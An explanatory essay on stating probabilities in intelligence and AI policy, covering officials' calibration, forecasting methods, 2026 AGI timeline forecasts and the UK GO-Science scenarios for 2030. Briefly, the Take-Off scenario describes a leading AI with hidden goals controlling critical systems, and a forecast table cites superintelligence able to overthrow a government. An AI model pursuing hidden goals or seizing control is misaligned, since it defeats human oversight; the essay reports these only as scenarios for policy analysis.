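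Ho and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to print the phrase and the numbers together, as in "very likely (90 to 95 per cent)". The analyst can then narrow the range when the evidence allows. Readers can misunderstand numbers too, taking "30 per cent" to mean at least 30, at most 30 or roughly 30, but these misunderstandings are smaller than the gap between 20 and 80 per cent that Kent found.

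### What happens when officials read numbers

Some agencies have resisted this remedy. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. The usual fear is that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, so that leaders stop looking for more information or take risks they would otherwise avoid. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in the survey experiments mentioned earlier, with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Most of the officials were military officers at about the rank of colonel, taking courses required for promotion.

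In one scenario, militants hold three American aid workers, and special forces have rehearsed a rescue. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were, the soldiers would "very likely" get them out alive. Others read the same account with "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information.

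One group of 199 officials read only this scenario. When likelihoods were given in numbers rather than words, their average support for the raid was lower (4.52 versus 5.33) and their support for waiting was higher (4.11 versus 3.14). Numbers therefore made these officials more cautious, the opposite of what the critics feared.

The result was less clear in the main group of 208 officials. They also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces fighting an insurgency, and each scenario had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. In the neutral version of the hostage rescue, which the other group had also read, numbers reduced support by 0.92 points. But across all the scenarios the reduction was only 0.10 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The online participants showed a larger overall reduction of 0.45 points.

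There is good evidence that stating likelihoods as numbers does not generally make people reckless, since Friedman and colleagues found no scenario in which numbers consistently raised support for risky action. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker and comes largely from one hostage scenario. All of this evidence concerns what people said they would support in hypothetical scenarios.

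Arithmetic may explain why that story had such an effect. "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds encouraging, but multiplying the corresponding figures, 65 and 80 per cent, gives the raid only a 52 per cent chance of bringing the hostages home. The combined chance is easier to notice with figures, because readers can multiply them. Participants also read that the militants would almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid failed. Friedman and colleagues do not settle whether the caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of acting on numbers. Participants who saw numbers reported no less confidence in their decisions, which counts against the idea that the figures simply confused them.

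Waiting can be the wrong choice when hostages may be moved or, in the minister's case, when attackers can strike before the work is finished. An analyst should use figures because they are clearer, not to make officials more cautious.

### What happens when people estimate in numbers

The second experiment concerned the people who produce estimates. The main group of officials and about half of the online participants answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 or whether, within six months, President Bashar al-Assad would be killed or no longer living in Syria. Some gave percentages and the rest chose from seven phrases. To compare the two kinds of answer fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted both to the same seven levels before calculating Brier scores.

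Officials who used percentages scored 14 per cent worse than officials who used words. Among online participants, the gap was 11 per cent. The main reason was overconfidence. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50, while their verbal answers were 19 points from it.

This is a reasonable argument for words, but it has limits. The gap shrank to 6 per cent among officials when Friedman and colleagues used a different conversion, based on how people usually understand the phrases. The gap also came mostly from the worst estimators. Officials who scored better than the median showed no significant difference between words and numbers. It may therefore be better to train the weaker estimators than to keep figures from everyone.

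Officials need the training. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries, gathered at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 58 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

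The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would have given a better score, 0.250, and 68 per cent of the officials did worse than that. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Of the participants, 96 per cent would have scored better if they had moved every answer closer to 50 per cent.

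Participants who used verbal terms were also overconfident. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. The officials taking part were even more overconfident about the future than about facts they could have looked up, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others for the chance that Islamic State had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to no more than 100 per cent. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110 per cent. A minister who asks only "will AI enable a major attack?" may get a higher figure than the evidence supports. The minister could easily check for this by asking half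 the advisers for the chance that no such attack happens.

A randomly chosen group of officials had two minutes of training before answering. They saw a graph of how overconfident earlier participants had been, and read that nearly all of those participants would have done better if they had been less certain. The trained officials' average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen the graph (lower is better). That is a large improvement for two minutes' reading, but they still did worse on average than someone who answered 50 per cent every time. Friedman surveyed each official only once, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

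David Mandel and Alan Barnes found the opposite fault, underconfidence, in 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit covering the Middle East. Events the analysts thought likely happened more often than their forecasts implied. The difference probably reflects how the judgements were made. Friedman's officials were answering a quiz from memory, while the Canadian forecasts came from an organisation with its own procedures. Friedman suggests that such procedures may check individuals' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. Studies of American intelligence forecasts have had mixed results, but they covered only 99 and 199 judgements.

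Officials who have read about overconfidence should therefore be careful about correcting for it. It is sensible to assume that a colleague who says in a meeting that she is 90 per cent sure is overconfident, but marking down the same figure from an office with a record like the Canadians' would make it less accurate.

### What rounding costs

Defenders of vague language sometimes argue that it protects analysts from their own overconfidence, because a forecast of 99 per cent becomes a milder "very likely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 percentage forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which 1,832 volunteers answered 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of the matching range on a verbal scale and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

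They tried the seven terms of Directive 203 and two coarser systems. Intelligence analysts often write only that they have "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence, which leaves three levels if readers treat the labels as probabilities. Phrases such as "we assess" leave two levels, because readers learn only that the analysts think something is more likely than not. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher figures mean a greater loss of accuracy.

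| Forecasters | Seven terms | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2 per cent of performers each year, lost the most accuracy from rounding because they were often nearly certain and right. If a forecaster gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it does not happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding to a three-level scale changes her forecast to 16.7 per cent and her score to 0.028, which is about 70 times worse.

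Friedman, Baker and colleagues conclude that vague language consistently loses information, even in forecasts by untrained volunteers. But the loss from using seven well-defined terms was very small for everyone except the superforecasters. "We assess" and "high confidence" caused much bigger losses, so an agency should give up those phrases first.

These figures also apply only to an ideal reader, who knows the scale and takes each phrase to mean the middle of its range. Readers of the IPCC's reports chose a number inside the official range only about a quarter of the time. Misunderstanding probably does more damage than rounding, but the figures measure only the effect of rounding. The figures also come from forecasts made on average 76 days before the answer was known, so they cannot show whether the difference between 15 and 20 per cent is meaningful in a forecast about AI in 2030.

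### Why agencies resisted crowd forecasting

The US intelligence agencies' research arm paid for the tournament that produced these forecasts. The Good Judgment Project won by combining many people's forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records, and then moving the combined figure further from 50 per cent. The last step makes sense because each person knows only part of the evidence, so an average of their views tends to be too close to 50 per cent. An hour of online training made individual forecasters more accurate, and those who trained or worked in teams could also draw finer distinctions between probabilities.

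Despite this success, the agencies did not make crowd forecasting a normal part of their work. One obstacle was that the method requires knowing whose forecasts have been good. Friedman notes that the US agencies have traditionally resisted proposals to collect systematic data on their accuracy, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group of officials he surveyed told him that feedback on their accuracy was new to them.

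The fear of criticism is reasonable, since an analyst who has put a figure in writing can't claim afterwards that she meant something else. But unless an agency scores its analysts' forecasts, it can't tell which analysts are usually wrong, and none of them can learn from their mistakes. The agency could share the scores with analysts privately, as Friedman did with his participants.

Dislike of percentages is another obstacle to using crowd forecasts, which depend on them. Officials may also have a better reason to hesitate. A minister who receives a forecast of 15 per cent from an analyst can ask her to explain it, but a combined figure from 500 people has no single line of reasoning behind it and would be hard to defend in public. This is a reason to use a crowd's forecast as a check on the analyst's rather than to do without one.

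### Probability and analytic confidence

The "low", "moderate" and "high" labels are supposed to describe analytic confidence (how well supported an estimate is), not probability. In practice the two get confused. In 2002 the US agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a 90 per cent chance, or a chance of about 60 per cent that most analysts agreed on. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning was intended. The agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election included a guide to 14 terms for probability, but Friedman, Baker and colleagues observe that its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Russia's president wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security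 Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how good the evidence was.

Even a label that clearly refers to confidence can omit information an official needs. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report separately on three parts of confidence: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness to new information. They consider evidence reliable when the estimate rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst already believed.

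President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95 per cent, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team had recently had a run of successes, whereas he had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and distrusted circumstantial evidence. The disagreement was useful because Obama learned what each figure was based on, which an average of 78 per cent would have hidden.

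Obama did not act at first. In autumn 2010 the CIA still had other ways to find out who lived there, and he told officials to try them. By the following spring they had run out of ideas, and every week of delay increased the risk that the occupants would leave. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the quality of the evidence and the level of disagreement had not changed much, but there was less chance of learning more. Obama ordered the raid.

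Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials respond to these distinctions without training. They gave 223 national security officials three scenarios, including another hostage rescue, and varied the probability, the amount of reliable evidence, the level of disagreement among analysts and whether further study could change the estimate. Officials were most willing to wait when more study could help, with ratings above 5 on a seven-point scale whether or not the analysts disagreed. When more study would change little, their willingness to wait was 5.01 if the analysts disagreed and 4.31 if the analysts mostly agreed. These were again stated preferences about invented cases, but they suggest that officials can use a fuller account of confidence when given one.

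In the minister's case, the analyst could write that the chance of an attack is about 15 per cent. She could add that attackers have shut down hospitals before, but never with the AI systems expected by 2030, and that a colleague puts the chance at 25 per cent because he expects faster progress in AI. She could also say that a six-month test of what AI agents can do could lower her estimate to 5 per cent or raise it to 45. The minister would learn none of this if she wrote only "low confidence".

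## Judging whether an AI risk can be given a probability

The analyst who put the chance of an attack on essential services at 15 per cent had at least some precedents to draw on, but Evan Hubinger had none when he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such extinction figures are guesses, and that governments should not base policy on them. They object to a government restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify to a sceptic, but they don't mind academics forecasting extinction or companies using the results.

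They see three possible ways to justify a probability: counting past cases, reasoning from a model of how the danger arises, or trusting the judgement of skilled forecasters. They think all three fail for the risk of human extinction from AI.

### Past frequencies

Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the problem is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for selling policies. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but Tetlock suggests that forecasters considering a Greek exit could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, the reference classes people have tried include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed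 many people. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people and whether they will lose control of it.

This is a sound objection to claiming that the probability can be derived from history, but it doesn't show that one-off events have no probability. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, but they object that the evidence for this particular event is very poor.

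A common reply is that a minister can't avoid using a probability, because choosing a policy already implies one. The break-even formula shows how far this is true. Suppose, as an invented example, that restricting the open release of AI models would cost £50 billion and remove 1 per cent of the chance of extinction. If we value extinction at £16,000 trillion, as before, the restriction breaks even when that chance is about 1 in 3,200. A minister who accepts those figures and still rejects the restriction is acting as if the chance were lower, even if they decline to name a probability.

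But the minister may doubt that the restriction would work. If it does not reduce the risk, no probability of extinction can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. Their disagreement with supporters of restrictions is then mainly about what restrictions do, and better estimates of the probability of extinction would not resolve it.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. Both points are fair. The essay leaves its case against restrictions for later, and that case needs evidence just as the extinction figures do.

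### A tested model

Some unprecedented dangers can be given defensible probabilities. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate the size of impact that would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

The closest equivalents in AI are models based on computing power. Sarma and colleagues describe Biological Anchors, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It projects when developers will be able to afford about as much computation as a human brain performs, and it gave a median date of around 2050 for AI that matches people. Analysts who later updated the trends got a date around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching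 it would be enough to produce such AI. Even a correct date would not show whether people could control the resulting system, and the risk of extinction depends on that control.

A rough model still has an advantage over a general sense of alarm, because other people can find out that it was wrong. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, provided an example in 2026. In August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its forecasters' dates had barely changed and that better modelling had left them "somewhat more confident". In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because it was using AI to do the research.

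Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In August, the model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November, even under their most aggressive assumptions. They published the miss and listed possible causes, but could not settle on one. The miss is a reason to trust the model less, though not to reject it, since a good model will sometimes produce a surprise of this size. Readers would not have had that reason if the group had written in August only that progress might be fast.

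### Forecasters' judgement

Without a frequency or a tested model, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few people changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less.

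The participants also wrote down their reasons. Some imagined an AI that wipes out humanity by cooling the planet so that computers run faster. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it gives the forecasters' hunches more authority than anyone else's.

Track records may not show which forecasters to believe about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions for Brier scores to show reliably that she was the worse forecaster.

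That number assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small gap between them. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. A forecaster who never went below 10 per cent would stand out after about 800 questions, roughly twice as many as the Good Judgment Project asked in four years. A long record could therefore expose someone who inflates every small risk to 10 per cent, but hardly anyone will ever have a record long enough to show that they inflate them to 1 per cent. The record would also be on other subjects, and being good at forecasting elections is not a reason to believe someone's forecast of an unprecedented event.

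Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to go into AI research and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive, and leave them out because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

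Refusing to give a number leaves this uncertainty in place and makes it harder to see. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her probability of disaster was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known that she put the chance of disaster at about one in seven.

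### What RAND found about forecasting methods

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects. The best-known milestone is AI that matches people at most kinds of valuable work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The dates forecast for its arrival have not yet passed, and the history of such predictions is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

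Rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, but changing the event being forecast can move them much further. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two events sound almost alike. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition so weak that the result meant little for policy.

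Sarma and colleagues rate the signals an official might use by how robust they are, meaning how consistent and independent. They give a high rating to trends in computing power and investment and to the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, a medium rating to the relationship between a model's size and its performance, and a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. A high rating doesn't mean that a signal predicts when AGI will arrive. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. An official can rely on that trend when planning for electricity demand, but it doesn't show what the resulting models will be able to do.

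The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates, but none seemed especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If all five groups moved their dates after seeing the same new model, their revisions give an official evidence of only one event.

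RAND's account of what AI can do, which dates from early 2026, is also out of date. It reported a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. AI solved one in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's result, which shows that the equations for the flow of fluids can sometimes "blow up". An expert who had said 81 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.036, and one who had said 30 per cent would have 0.49. One question is not enough to tell who is better calibrated, but this is one of the few long-range AI forecasts that people can already score.

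### Forecasts at the end of 2026

A large panel of experts surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 still gave late dates for AGI. The survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

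An official could easily misread "2050", which is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The experts gave a 20 per cent chance that the panel would never agree it had arrived. If we include that possibility, the year by which they think agreement is more likely than not is closer to 2057. The panellists were also predicting the panel's opinion, which may lag behind the technology. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers pointed out that it had presented predictions of how panellists would vote as probabilities of the events themselves.

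In November 2026, several well-known forecasters gave much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons is how fast AI has progressed in mathematics. He argues that AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because laboratories mostly want methods that work and rarely need new theory. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability.

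Two weeks later, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed about whether AI systems could improve AI research enough to make progress very rapid without more computing power. Kokotajlo thought this more likely than not within three years, while Erdil put the probability at 10 to 20 per cent because he considers the evidence insufficient. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's own estimate, given that month.

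| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (April–May) | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
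| Patel | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because most are about different events. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, so some of its members may have changed their minds since. But Erdil and Kokotajlo were talking about the same event in the same week, so differences in wording or timing don't explain why one gave it more than twice the probability the other did.

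Whether that gap matters depends on the decision. Patel reports that both men thought the situation was serious enough to need a plan, whichever of them was right. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. A minister could therefore start planning without settling their disagreement, but it would be harder to decide on a pause without settling it.

Kokotajlo's dates show why RAND rates specific dates so low. He led the writing of the scenario AI 2027, and Sarma and colleagues record that in late 2025 he moved his AGI date from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median date for the automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. These dates are for different milestones, and he deserves credit for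 changing his mind in public. Still, an official who had timed a programme to any of them would have had to reschedule it within months.

### Short-range forecasts and their records

Forecasts that come due within months are easier to judge. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion with a different set of questions. An analyst can therefore get a cheap second opinion from an AI model on a short, well-defined question and check how well such models have done before. But a typical question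 in these contests is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, which is very different from predicting AGI and even more different from predicting extinction.

Some short-range forecasts about AI itself also have a track record. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring survey, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had underestimated the pace of progress.

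Other forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with events and found progress running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. By November their group's newer model had erred in the opposite direction. An official who moved every AI forecast earlier, or every one later, would have made some of these forecasts worse.

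A good forecasting record is useful only if the milestones forecast bear on the decision. The minister would learn little about attacks on water networks from knowing whether an AI can finish a three-hour programming task. It would be more useful to ask forecasters whether AI agents will break into control systems unaided in the six-month test. The minister could score their answers within a year.

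### Four questions to ask before giving a probability

The analyst should first ask whether anyone has defined the event. "A major attack by 2030" became usable only when somebody defined "major". "Extinction through AI" is clear about the outcome but less clear about the cause, and it leaves out what people do in the meantime. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that we can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to divert it, but that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary business. A forecaster must therefore state which policies she assumes. Christiano does this when he gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can.

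She should then look for a reference class. Earlier attacks are an imperfect reference class for the minister's question, but they give her a starting point that she can adjust and defend. She has no comparable reference class for extinction.

Next, she asks whether independent methods agree. For the attack, she could compare the record of past incidents, the results of a test on a replica network, and the estimates of forecasters who have seen neither. For extinction, the median estimates of the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight after months of discussion, and neither group had a tested model to rely on.

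Finally, it matters whether anyone will be able to score the forecast. Officials will know by January 2031 whether the attack happened, even if they still argue about whether AI enabled it. Hubinger's estimate is harder to score, because nobody would be left to do so after extinction, and humanity's survival through the decade would be little help in judging it. Survival was the more likely outcome whether the true chance of extinction was 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

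The minister's question does well enough on these tests for the analyst to write "about 15 per cent" and give her range and reasons. The question of extinction does badly on all four. She can still report that informed estimates run from almost zero to well over 10 per cent, name the people who hold them and explain why they differ, but she should not reduce them to a single figure. She would do better to spend her time on nearer-term questions on which the same people disagree, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's answer to that question changed several forecasts within a week in November.

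## Building scenarios for AI policy

An analyst who can't put a defensible number on a risk can still describe what might happen. But if she just lists the futures that occur to her, they will probably be the ones she already worried about. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, has twice used a more systematic method to describe how AI might develop by 2030.

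### How GO-Science built its first scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how GO-Science built its scenarios. Staff worked quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, and they consulted more than 70 experts. They began with 27 important but uncertain factors, such as whether AI would improve itself and whether a shortage of computing power would hold it back. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

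For each uncertainty, the team described two extremes that seemed plausible for 2030. For capability, the low extreme was AI that only responds to requests, under human supervision, and the high extreme was an early form of AGI that could set its own goals. Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 32 combinations, which is too many to plan with.

The team then compared each extreme with every other, looking for pairs that could not plausibly occur together. If the experts had decided, for example, that weak AI would never be widely used, they would have eliminated eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still go either way. Ruling out four pairs can be enough to cut 32 combinations to 13, the number GO-Science had left. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, and staff wrote a story for each.

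This method makes analysts consider combinations they would otherwise have missed, and it lets others check their reasoning at each step. Its main simplification is using two extremes, which GO-Science admits is "unrealistically binary". Staff restored the intermediate levels when they wrote the stories.

The vote is harder to defend because the experts chose scenarios for variety and interest, so the final five are neither the most likely futures nor a fair sample of the 13. None of the five scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. An official who mistook them for the full range of futures would have concluded that close cooperation was impossible, when the experts had only not selected a scenario that included it.

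GO-Science also deliberately left out futures that were mostly benign. It wanted scenarios that gave policymakers problems to solve, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action anyway. That makes sense for testing a safety policy, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on AI in hospitals, because the scenarios don't show what the country would lose by being too cautious.

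### The 2026 update

In 2023 it seemed possible that AI in 2030 would still only respond to requests, and the original scenarios included this as an extreme. That extreme was obsolete by 2026, when AI agents were already planning and completing long tasks with little human help. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, replaced all the original scenarios. It treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because companies can use AI heavily without cutting jobs.

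Each uncertainty now has a score from 1 to 5. Six uncertainties with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, and GO-Science again settled on five scenarios. Four develop themes from the first set, while Augmented Growth is new and gives a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
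| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026.

Grouping the scenarios by the pace of AI progress shows how outcomes can differ at the same level of capability. AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier anyone can download powerful models and attackers generally outpace defenders. A minister comparing the two can see that slower progress would not guarantee fewer attacks. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of capability, but unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second.

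The scenarios allow no such comparison for accelerated progress. Take-Off is the only scenario of that kind, and in it the leading AI has hidden goals and controls critical systems. No scenario describes very rapid progress in which developers keep control, so an official can't tell how much of the danger comes from speed alone. GO-Science's experts may have thought such a future unlikely, but estimates of likelihood are "outside the scope" of the exercise.

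If scenarios have no likelihoods attached, experts who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on a set of them, and no department can ignore one because it has the lowest probability. (Climate scientists have long disagreed about the same choice.) The disadvantage is that users have to supply their own weights, as the health department did when it adapted the set and kept only the three scenarios with the most advanced AI. GO-Science also implies some weights. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain "highly concentrated", which implies that Open Frontier is unlikely, since many companies and countries compete at the frontier in that scenario.

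Both sets also assume that the UK government does nothing new, much as the break-even calculation used the chance of an attack if nobody hardened the networks. This gives every department the same baseline, so each can add its own policy and see what changes. But GO-Science called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, so none of the scenarios is likely to come true exactly as written. A minister who read them as forecasts would probably expect too much harm.

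The assumption is also hard to keep to. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes nations (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agree on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain could hardly join such an agreement without adopting a policy.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Suppose an analyst describes how a hostile state might cut off the power. The state obtains an AI agent that can break into control systems, a crisis gives it a reason to attack, its leaders approve the plan, the agent gets past the utility's defences, and the power stays off for a day. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

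Many readers would guess higher, because every step sounds probable and helps explain the next. They may even judge the full story more likely than the bare statement that a hostile state will cut off the power. The story can't be more likely, because the bare statement covers it and every other way a hostile state could cut off the power. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

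The same arithmetic gives the probability of only one route to a power cut. A power cut may still be likely, because there are other routes, including some that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a story about AI and gets a small number has shown that the story is improbable, but the harm at the end of it may not be.

Considering several stories can make all of them seem too likely. In experiments described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises led experts to assign probabilities that summed to more than one. The more open-minded experts, who were usually his better forecasters, were more susceptible to this effect. After a day-long workshop on the minister's question, for example, an analyst might give four rival futures probabilities of 40, 35, 30 and 25 per cent, which add up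 to 130 per cent, even though she could defend each figure by pointing to its story.

She could divide each figure by 1.3, which gives about 31, 27, 23 and 19 per cent. The shares then add up to 100 per cent, but if one future seemed likely only because its story was vivid, its share is still too high. She has also assigned no probability to a future that resembles none of the four.

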